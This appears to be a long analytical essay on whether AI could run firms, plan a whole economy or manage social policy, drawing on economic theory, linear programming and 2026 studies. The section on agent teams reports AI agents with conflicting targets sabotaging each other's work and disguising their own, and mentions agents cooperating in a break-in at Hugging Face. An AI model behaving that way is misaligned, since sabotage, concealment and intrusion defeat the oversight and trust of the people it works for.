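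Failures make the savings smaller than the success rate suggests, because the client pays for computing on failed attempts too. Freelancers earned an average of 633 dollars per project. A client who let Fable 5 try every project first, and paid a freelancer whenever it failed, would avoid the fee 15.8 per cent of the time, saving about 100 dollars per project before computing costs. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to 150 dollars of computing per project. They set the limit so that few attempts would reach it, but an average computing cost of 100 dollars would cancel the saving, even before the client paid anyone to inspect the work.

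Inspecting work is hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it until its scores for older models agreed with the human ones. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the true figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model, and a judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model. An AI manager that relied on this judge would overestimate how often its staff succeeded.

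Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. The models finished some jobs that take a professional hours, but still could not do some that take a few minutes, such as transcribing music. AI therefore can't be expected to master an hour's work before a week's, and a week's work before the running of a department.

Newer models score higher, but on a different test. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6. The testers can verify the outcomes of these tasks, and AI does best at that kind of work. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to clients or waiting months for the result, so neither test covers much of what a manager does.

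In 2026, AI companies probably make the largest-scale business use of AI, for programming. Anthropic also uses large numbers of agents to search open-source software for security flaws. People still decide the purpose of the work in both cases.

### Teams of agents

Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI progress is accelerating, wrote an essay titled *Can a million AI agents create superintelligence?* James Evans and his co-authors, who reject the idea of a single giant mind, argue in an extract on The Living Library that transformative intelligence emerges from social organisation. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, admires Evans's research but treats the idea of a coming collective superintelligence as part of the AI industry's narrative.

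The best evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments, published in August. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and specialised without being told to. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the team's finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and once Anthropic excluded those, the two methods were about equally efficient. But the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the team found flaws that the separate agents missed.

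A better model made more difference than teamwork did. The same arrangement running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together in twelve hours, and all the games were bad. Making one agent the chief executive changed little, as in Project Vend. Older models wrote hundreds of conflicting pieces of code, most of which never became part of the game. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its code accepted. Coordination improved within a few model generations, so poor coordination is weak evidence of a permanent limit. But even the well-coordinated teams lacked judgment about what makes a game fun.

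Groups of AI agents also lost information when they talked among themselves. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire, and divided the facts so that the ones all four knew pointed to the wrong answer. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. With Claude Mythos 5, they chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

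This supports Patel's point about shared memory, because one AI that has read everything does better than a committee of AIs that have each read a quarter of it. It also shows the problem a firm faces when it has more facts than one AI can take in. Claudius, for example, had to keep notes because the full history of a single vending fridge was too long to process at once.

Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a project. In another, agents sharing a computer system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Human loan officers make different errors, some of which cancel out, but copies of one AI loan officer could all approve the same bad loan.

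The agents did worst when their targets conflicted, as the targets of departments in real companies often do. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began to shut down each other's work and disguise their own. With some older models, most of these conflicts ended by force or not at all, but 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Large numbers of agents can cooperate when they share an aim, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed, so a firm's owners would have reason to worry about agents working together as well as about agents failing to.

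### What better management would add to output

Better management raises output. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to Indian textile factories, which learned to track faults, repair machines on schedule and keep their stockrooms in order. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. If AI brought the same gain to every firm in an economy over ten years, it would add about 1.6 percentage points to growth each year. That would be a large increase, but far short of explosive growth, and it would end after the decade.

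A larger gain requires AI to do the work as well as manage it. The constant-elasticity formula that describes chips and thinking in AI research also applies to tasks across an economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, and with equal weight on every task, it becomes

output = 1 / (average of 1/x over all tasks)

where x is the amount done of each task. When AI makes a task free, x becomes unlimited and 1/x falls to zero. If half of all tasks become free and people do as much of the others as before, the average halves and output doubles. If nine tenths become free, output rises tenfold.

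People whose tasks AI has taken over can also move to the remaining tasks. If AI does half of the tasks, twice as many people work on each of the others, and output doubles again.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if people stay in their old tasks | Output if freed workers move to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
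| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The right-hand column assumes that a former accountant makes as good a nurse as anyone else, so the true gain is probably between the two columns. In both, nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Most disagreement about AI and growth is over how soon, if ever, an economy will automate those tasks.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, but its players' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Music therefore gets more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a hospital spends half its budget on office work and half on nursing. If AI makes the office work a hundred times cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, office work falls to 9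 per cent of spending. The hospital gains a great deal, but further progress in office work would hardly help because nursing now makes up almost all of its costs.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that an economy can keep automating tasks forever without growing any faster, because the automated tasks keep shrinking as a share of spending. Work that is essential and hard to improve limits growth.

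*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, uses the history of automation in America to estimate how much these weak links would limit growth from AI. In their model, AI speeds up growth so slowly that output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and only 19 per cent higher in 2060. The weakness of this forecast is that it is based on machines that each did a few things. A system that could learn any office job in a month would automate work much faster than looms and tractors did.

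### How much growth, and how soon

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI could make economies grow much faster. Today a country that doubles its machines and buildings but not its workers gets only about 27 per cent more output, if machines and buildings account for 35 per cent of production. If AI can do every task, output is no longer limited by work that only humans can do. The country can then build workers as well, and doubling both doubles output. Some of that output then pays for more chips and robots, which increase output further.

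They think it's plausible that the economy would grow about ten times faster than today if AI could replace human labour broadly, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident of it. Regulation or shortages of physical inputs, among other things, could prevent it.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power and better software let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Under the model's standard settings, economic growth rises to many times today's rate well before AI can do every task. This result depends on how much computing power it takes to automate each further task, which nobody has measured for most jobs.

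Daron Acemoglu reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by multiplying a few numbers. AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy. In about 23 per cent of those, using it would pay within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent. The average saving in these tasks is about 14 per cent of costs. So

gain in productivity = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

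over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. He thought even this was probably too high, since the experiments behind it used tasks that are easy to learn.

The method is sound for small changes, but its inputs are based on the AI of 2023. If AI were profitable to use in all of the affected tasks and halved their costs, the same calculation would give a gain of 10 per cent over the decade, or about 1 per cent a year. That would be fifteen times Acemoglu's figure but still far short of explosive growth, which would require AI to do most of the tasks he left out.

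Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people and institutions will slow AI's effect on the economy more than technical limits will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and getting those products widely adopted. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings, jobs and training around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous and the law requires somebody to be accountable for them.

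The economic data for 2026 look more like the slow forecasts than the fast ones. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* tracks twelve possible signs that AI is transforming the whole economy, and in May seven of them showed no evidence of it. Business surveys show a small change in employment. In S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026*, the share of firms that had cut staff because of AI over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. The previous survey had found a neutral or slightly positive effect.

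These figures count against anyone who expected explosive growth by now, but they don't show which of the other views is right. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 per cent a year is far too small to see in national statistics, and so are the effects Jones and Tonetti forecast for the first fifteen years. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about AI that can replace most labour, and an AI that fails at five out of six freelance projects cannot do that. If they are right, the statistics might look ordinary until shortly before growth took off. The sixfold rise in the Remote Labor Index is a reason not to assume that growth will stay as ordinary as it was in 2026.

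The best early sign of AI taking charge would be companies built around it from the start. The delay Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes largely from old organisations having to change, which new companies don't have to do. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the coming years, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Automated management spreads over the following years, while people still do much of the physical work until cheap robots arrive. A new hospital with AI managers could similarly open without a billing department, but it would still need a licence, patients who trusted it and enough nurses.

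## Whether a superintelligence could plan a whole economy

An AI that runs one company can look up the price of steel and see what its customers will pay. If it ran the whole economy, it would also own the steelworks, so steel would have no market price. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner without such prices could tell a good plan from a wasteful one.

### The debate from 1920 to 1967

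Ludwig von Mises started the debate over whether a state could plan a whole economy with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Suppose a state that owns every factory wants to build a railway through hilly country. A tunnel would take more steel, and a route around the hills would take more land. Engineers can list the quantities, but they can't subtract tonnes of steel from hectares of land. A private company compares the routes by what they cost in money. Mises argued that steelworks, machines and land have meaningful prices only where owners buy and sell them, so the state could not work out which route was cheaper.

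The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would announce a price for steel and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at that price. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up.

Friedrich Hayek objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that economists who treated planning as a calculation had assumed away the hard part, which was getting the facts. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, breaks his argument into five parts:

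- No single mind ever has all the facts a plan needs, because each person holds only a few of them.
- Many of these facts concern a particular time and place, and people often can't put them into words.
- Circumstances keep changing, so a central office would react late even to facts it could collect.
- Prices let people who know very little about the whole economy make decisions that fit together.
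- Prices work this way only where there are property rights and competition.

In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why.

Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could solve the whole system of equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a calculating device from before the age of electronics. His reply answers the complaint that there are too many equations to solve, but not Hayek's objection, because someone still has to supply the correct numbers.

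### Planning as linear programming

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to express the planner's problem mathematically. His method, now called linear programming, finds the quantities that give the greatest total value without exceeding fixed supplies. It assumes that the thousandth unit of a product takes the same inputs as the first. The American George Dantzig later invented the simplex method for the US Air Force to solve such problems. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) reports that the simplex method is still among the most widely used tools for supply chains.

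Imagine an economy that makes only bicycles and stoves. It produces x thousand bicycles, worth 3 each, and y thousand stoves, worth 4 each. Both take one unit of labour per thousand. A thousand bicycles take one unit of energy and a thousand stoves take three. The economy has 4 units of labour and 6 of energy, so the planner has to

maximise 3x + 4y, with x + y ≤ 4 (labour) and x + 3y ≤ 6 (energy)

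In a linear problem, at least one corner of the permitted region is always a best plan. Making only bicycles gives x = 4 and a value of 12, and making only stoves gives y = 2 and a value of 8. The maximum value is 13, at the corner where both supplies run out (x = 3, y = 1).

The shadow price of a resource is the extra value the plan would gain from one more unit of it. With 5 units of labour instead of 4, the best plan is 4,500 bicycles and 500 stoves. Its value is 15.5, up from 13, so the shadow price of labour is 2.5. A similar calculation gives 0.5 for energy.

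Managers could use these prices without seeing the whole plan. At 2.5 for labour and 0.5 for energy, bicycles cost 3 to make and stoves cost 4, so both break even. If an engineer proposed a heater that took as much labour and energy as a stove but was worth only 3.5, the manager could reject it immediately because it would make a loss. Kantorovich had thus found prices for the means of production in an economy where nobody trades them, which Mises had thought impossible. But the planner still needs the values 3 and 4, and somebody has to report how much energy a stove takes.

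*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies this mathematics to an economy in which machines do all the production and management. The aim is to maximise what people consume, weighted by the prices they pay. McAllester shows that no small change can improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. Profit-seeking agents would therefore have no reason to change a central planner's best plan.

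The model is static and linear, and it takes every input requirement as known. It identifies a good plan but doesn't show whether a planner or a market would be more likely to find it. McAllester's planner also relies on a market for consumer goods, because the weights come from what people buy. He sets aside the problem that this gives rich people's preferences more weight than poor people's.

### Computing the plan

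The best-known estimate of how long the calculation would take comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). It starts from a count of 12 million different products in the Soviet Union in 1983. Commercial software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, which Shalizi generously cut to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. A thousand places would make 12 billion variables.

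The steps required by the best guaranteed methods grew roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. With a thousand times as many variables, a plan that took one second to compute would therefore take about 30 billion times as long, or about a thousand years. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent.

| Steps grow in proportion to | Time to plan with 12 billion variables |
|---|---|
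| n^3.5 | 1,000 years |
| n^2.5 | 1 year |
| n^2 | 12 days |
| n | 17 minutes |

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released several AI-produced results on linear programming, which the mathematician Gil Kalai calls big progress (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). One was a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the limit on its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Earlier guarantees allowed more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits, as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

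This settles a famous theoretical question but barely changes Shalizi's estimate. In his formula, running time rises only slowly with precision, so removing that dependence saves little time. The estimate depends on the power of n, which can be high or low in a strongly polynomial algorithm.

A better reason to doubt the thousand-year estimate is that it comes from a worst-case guarantee. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that in practice the simplex method "has always run fast". Shalizi acknowledged that real economies might have a structure that makes planning easier, but he doubted it, because every industry competes for the same workers. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he also warned that spreading such a problem over many processors does little to speed it up unless the problem splits into nearly separate parts. But he called the difficulties a matter of scale,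 not principle, and expected planners to handle larger problems as computers improved.

Fixed costs are a more serious mathematical difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, so a planner can't schedule half a flight. Problems with many such all-or-nothing choices are no longer linear, and no known method solves them all quickly. Markets don't solve them either, and industries with high fixed costs often become monopolies. A superintelligent planner would only have to do better than real markets, which are far from the mathematical optimum. Computation is the obstacle to planning that more intelligence and more chips are most likely to overcome.

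### Collecting what people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the best case that AI also weakens Hayek's argument. They say that AI turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and lets a central office process far more data at once. Hayek thought the person on the spot would know about half-empty lorries and surplus stock. Walmart's head office can now learn such things from its sales records, often before a shopkeeper would notice them. AI can also learn from recordings of the best workers doing their jobs, and so pick up skills that workers could never explain.

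Sensors could report the state of every machine and warehouse shelf to a superintelligent planner. Every household could have an AI agent that tracked its habits, asked about its plans and passed its wishes to the planner. The planner would then get information from everyone every minute, instead of waiting for forms from the provinces as Hayek's planner had to.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal model compares two ways of running a chain of cafés. If the managers own their cafés, they have more reason to put effort into learning local tastes, because they could profit from that knowledge on their own. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them. Let c be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and a the share of that value a manager could get without headquarters. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K, central ownership is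 better whenever

c > (N/K) · (1 + a · (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and a set at 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 6 times as valuable to justify central ownership if headquarters can follow only 20 of the cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. These figures apply only when local knowledge can be passed on. If it can't, the model leads to Hayek's answer, and the managers should own the cafés.

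American retailing has moved in the direction they predict. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer to schedule when each shop mixed dough and gave out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today.

But Mrs. Fields and Walmart plan inside a market. Their suppliers quote prices, their customers can go elsewhere, and a chain that plans badly loses money to one that plans well. Their success shows that a large organisation can plan with good information, but much of that information comes from the market around it. The economist Avi Goldfarb also doubts whether a model of a firm can support conclusions about command economies. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he adds that AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. Much of a franchise's expertise, such as forecasting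 demand and managing suppliers, is held at headquarters. If AI gives that expertise to the owner of a single restaurant, the owner may no longer need the chain.

Some kinds of knowledge remain hard to centralise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare situations, which provide little data to learn from, although they expect AI to get better at these. They also raise the problem that AI systems themselves add to the number of things a planner has to consider. If each of 50,000 factories had an AI agent that could redesign a product overnight, find a substitute for a scarce part, or guess what the planner would do next and prepare for it, the planner's model of the economy would be out of date by morning. A superintelligence could easily plan the Soviet economy of 1983, but the economy it would actually have to plan would be full of systems nearly as clever as itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig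 still expect centralisation to gain overall if communication keeps getting cheaper and the largest models keep improving.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further and argues that knowledge of time and place is unattainable even in principle. One of its examples is how much fire insurance suits a particular house. The example is weak because an insurer with a drone and the building plans could learn most of what matters. It is harder to find out what the owner would most hate to lose, and the owner may never have thought about it.

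Gogoll identifies knowledge that neither a planner nor a market collects well. A programmer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, and consider this a technical detail. The managers who would see a privacy problem don't know about it. A company can learn from prices that copper is scarce, but it has no similar signal that a product is doing harm. Gogoll's paper is a conceptual argument about software companies, with a formal sketch and no measurements, so applying it to a national plan is an extrapolation. A superintelligence that had read both the code and the privacy law might notice the connection sooner than people do, but only if it were looking for harm, and a plan that measures only output gives it no reason to look.

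### False reports

Suppose the manager of the stove factory tells the planner that a thousand stoves take 4 units of energy, when they really take 3. The planner solves the problem again with x + 4y ≤ 6 as the energy limit.

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles (thousands) | 3 | 3.33 |
| Stoves (thousands) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Value of the plan | 13 | 12.67 |
| Energy the planner allocates | 6 | 6 |
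| Energy the factories need | 6 | 5.33 |
| Shadow price of labour | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| Shadow price of energy | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The manager now has 0.67 units of energy that the planner doesn't know about, and could use it to make next year's target easier to reach or trade it for favours from another factory. At its true shadow price of 0.5, the hidden energy is worth 0.33, the same value the plan has lost. The false report also distorts decisions elsewhere. Because it makes the shadow price of energy appear to be 0.33 instead of 0.5, the planner might turn down a power station that was worth building.

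More computing power does not fix a plan based on wrong numbers, because the computer has already found the best plan for those numbers. Shalizi writes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planners.

A superintelligence could plan better than Soviet officials did. It could work out from physics roughly how much energy a stove should take, compare a factory with others, and put a meter on the production line. But the meter wouldn't show how little energy the factory could have used, so a manager who expects a smaller allowance after an efficient year could waste energy by letting the ovens run hot. Checking quality is difficult too. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), about a novel set among Soviet planners, remarks that a factory judged by quantity does better with ten million defective products than with slightly fewer excellent ones.

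The planner could also penalise people for exaggerating their needs. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates 1,500 participants who ask for resources and an auditor that penalises requests that look too high. Participants who exaggerated ended up worse off by 0.67 on average, on a scale where the average allocation is 1. The penalties worked because the auditor already had a fair estimate of what everyone needed, but a real planner would be asking for reports because it lacked such an estimate. Everyone in the simulation also exaggerated at once, which cancelled much of the advantage of doing so.

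Some limits apply however intelligent the planner is. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private and are free to walk away, no set of rules can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The theorem applies equally to markets. A planner could get around it and be more efficient than a market by forcing people to take part, but many people would not want it to have that power.

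The incentive problem would change more if AI replaced the managers. Copies of one system that all cared only about the plan's success would have no motive to hide energy from it. This is probably the best argument that superintelligent planning would differ in kind from Soviet planning. The argument depends on every copy keeping the same goal under pressure. In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents with conflicting targets have already disguised their work from one another. Workers and customers would still be human and have their own reasons to exaggerate what they need.

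### Wants that people form by choosing

Even with honest managers and perfect sensors, a planner might not know what people want, because people often don't know yet themselves. Someone who has never owned a bicycle finds out whether she likes cycling to work by doing it for a month, and if an AI agent interviewed her beforehand, she could only guess.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) that people who study finance learn how markets work and also discover their own needs and preferences. In their mathematical model, people put less effort into learning when AI gives them advice that fits their situation. That effort also adds to the general knowledge everyone shares, which could gradually disappear as a result, according to Stone Center's summary of the paper, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). The model shows only that such a collapse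 is possible. It also applies to AI shopping assistants in a market, so it is a reason to let people make their own choices in both planned and market economies.

A planner could let people choose goods by giving everyone tokens to spend and adjusting production according to what they buy. Shalizi says he doesn't see how that differs from a market. Lange's planning board also left consumers free to buy what they liked. Even advocates of planning tend to let consumers choose what to buy, so the dispute is mainly about how to allocate the things used in production, such as steel, machines and factories.

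New products are harder to plan, because nobody can ask for something that doesn't exist. If one investor turns an inventor down, the inventor can try another, but a single planner's refusal is final. A superintelligence would presumably reject fewer good ideas. It could also fund several competing teams, if the plan set aside resources for projects that would probably fail.

Most of these difficulties would shrink in an economy productive enough to make as much of everything as people could use, a case Shalizi considers. Every shadow price would then be zero, and people could take what they liked. He sees no contradiction in this, but thinks it would require either volunteers or automation "to the point of AI". Some goods, such as houses with a view of the sea, would still be scarce.

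### A simulated contest between a planner and markets

The reporting experiment is part of a larger simulation, the most direct comparison of planning and markets among the 2026 papers. It creates artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, calculates what each sector must produce and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. A second, improved market has smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The simulation scores all three on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution.

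| | Planner | Ordinary market | Improved market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten initial economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Average loss, five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Unmet essential demand in a fuel shortage | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The planner won in all fifteen economies. It also won in five searches for conditions that would make it lose, but these searches were short, at 18 steps each.

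Fernández Salguero acknowledges that these results do not show that planning is better. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of the sectors had no firm at all, roughly the share expected if 140 firms were placed in 150 sectors at random. Firms could not move into an empty sector, however high the price rose, although drawing firms towards shortages is a main function of markets. The planner knew exactly which industries supplied which others, and its estimates of demand were off by only about 3 per cent. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

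The simulation therefore leaves out most of the difficulties that Hayek and Mises described and that Soviet managers created. It is useful as a design that others could improve. A fair version would give both sides the same technology, let firms enter and invent, and make the planner depend on reports from agents who gain by lying.

### One planner or many trading agents

Superintelligence could take the form of millions of AI agents that buy, sell and invest for people and firms, rather than a single planner. Each agent would use information about its own client and respond to prices. This would use AI's skill without collecting everyone's knowledge in one place.

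McAllester's result means that a planner has no built-in advantage over trading agents when all the facts are known, because the best plan is the same under both arrangements. When facts are missing or false, trading has some advantages. An agent that overstates its costs loses orders to a cheaper rival, whereas a manager who overstates them to a planner gets a larger allowance. A planner's bad forecast also hurts everyone, rather than just the firms that relied on it. Trading may be easier to compute as well. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that traders who bargain in pairs get close to a balance of supply and demand in a number of steps that grows as n^2, although the outcome depends partly on who happened to meet whom.

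Markets of AI agents have their own faults. In recent tests, agents fixed prices and accepted the first offer they received, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A deeper problem concerns the second welfare theorem, a standard result in economics. According to this theorem, a government can under certain conditions reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier (2026) shows in *Post-AGI Economies* that the theorem needs further conditions when agents are superintelligent. For example, the agents must not manipulate what people want, and institutions must be able to verify what the agents have done.

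Manipulation matters because economists judge a market by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If a seller's AI can change those preferences, customers may be satisfied with something they would once have refused. Perrier's paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the conditions would fail. A central planner would fail the same test more easily, because it could make its plan look successful by persuading people to want whatever it had produced. It would also have no rival with a reason to expose it.

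The evidence favours many trading agents over one central planner, but by less than Hayek's admirers tend to think. Nobody has tried either arrangement with advanced AI on a national scale, and the Soviet record is weaker evidence than it appears because the Soviet Union never came close to planning by Kantorovich's methods. The main objections to a central planner are that people would give it false reports and that many of their wants have not yet formed. Greater intelligence would help least with these problems. Planning would probably still spread within firms and in emergencies, where the goal is clear and speed matters more than variety.

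Electricity supply already combines central planning with competition. In much of the United States, a grid operator solves a large optimisation problem about every five minutes. Competing firms submit the prices at which they are willing to generate, a central computer chooses the cheapest combination that the lines can carry, and the shadow price at each point on the network becomes the price of electricity there. This works unusually well because every unit of electricity is alike and meters show immediately who has delivered. Even so, the operators need monitors to watch for firms that overstate their costs.

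## AI in public administration and social policy

A power grid operator has a clear goal, and meters show within minutes whether the operator is meeting it. A welfare office has no comparably quick measure of success, and citizens disagree about its purpose. The claim that AI would manage social life better than people do also combines three separate tasks: predicting what will happen to people, designing the rules they live under, and settling their disagreements. So far AI has done worst at prediction, though many people would expect it to do best there.

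### Predicting people's lives

In 2017, researchers in 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of several thousand American teenagers had turned out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study that had interviewed children born in large cities around 2000, along with their parents and teachers, over time. The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

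The organisers scored each entry with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect entry would score 1, and an entry no better than guessing the average would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

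Salganik and his colleagues also tried a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the rest. The teams had used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the problem was probably not that every team had failed to find the right algorithm.

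The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The chosen model's R² was typically only 0.01 higher than that of a regression with a single variable.

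A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The models scored 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other and 0.62 for the child's height, but much of the answer already existed when the child was nine. A regression using only a child's sex and relative height at nine predicted height about as well as the full procedure. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar illusion in forecasts of scientists' careers. The h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, looks easy to predict mainly because it accumulates over time.

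A few thousand families may also be too few for machine learning. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest with far more data, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers of the whole population, with records of income, work, housing and family going back to about 1995. Others used a survey of a much smaller group.

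| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
| Of those predicted to have a child, share who did | 55% | 91% |
| Of those who had a child, share the model found | 64% | 66% |
| Combined score (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The comparison slightly favours the survey model, because births were more common among the people surveyed. But the register model still did no better when the organisers tested both models on the same people. Training it on about 4 million people instead of about 100,000 barely improved its score.

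The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model based on that question alone scored 0.64. The state had a quarter-century of records on these people, but the records didn't contain everything they knew about their own plans. This is a small example of the problem of dispersed knowledge that economic planners face.

### Errors that no model can remove

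Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = variation among people who look identical in the data + squared error in estimating their average

A better model reduces only the second part. Suppose a thousand children have identical records at age nine, and their grades at fifteen range from 1.5 to 4 with an average of 3. Even the best possible model predicts 3 for all of them and is wrong about most.

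To find out where the variation comes from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American study. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood but struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles normally did well at his online school. During the one term that counted for the study, he took his lessons in the basement, where he played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Both events happened after the last data used for the predictions were collected. Another child, Lola, did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning. This help could have been recorded, but none of the surveys included a question about it.

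Error is therefore "irreducible" only for a given set of data and gap in time. An AI that spoke to Charles every week would have learned about the basement. Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate how much uncertainty would remain with much better information. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and biological luck, such as how many months a couple takes to conceive. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey version of the task. The best real model scored 0.76, so there is room for improvement. The true ceiling is probably lower than in the simulation, though, because the simulated people never changed their minds and their partners always agreed with them.

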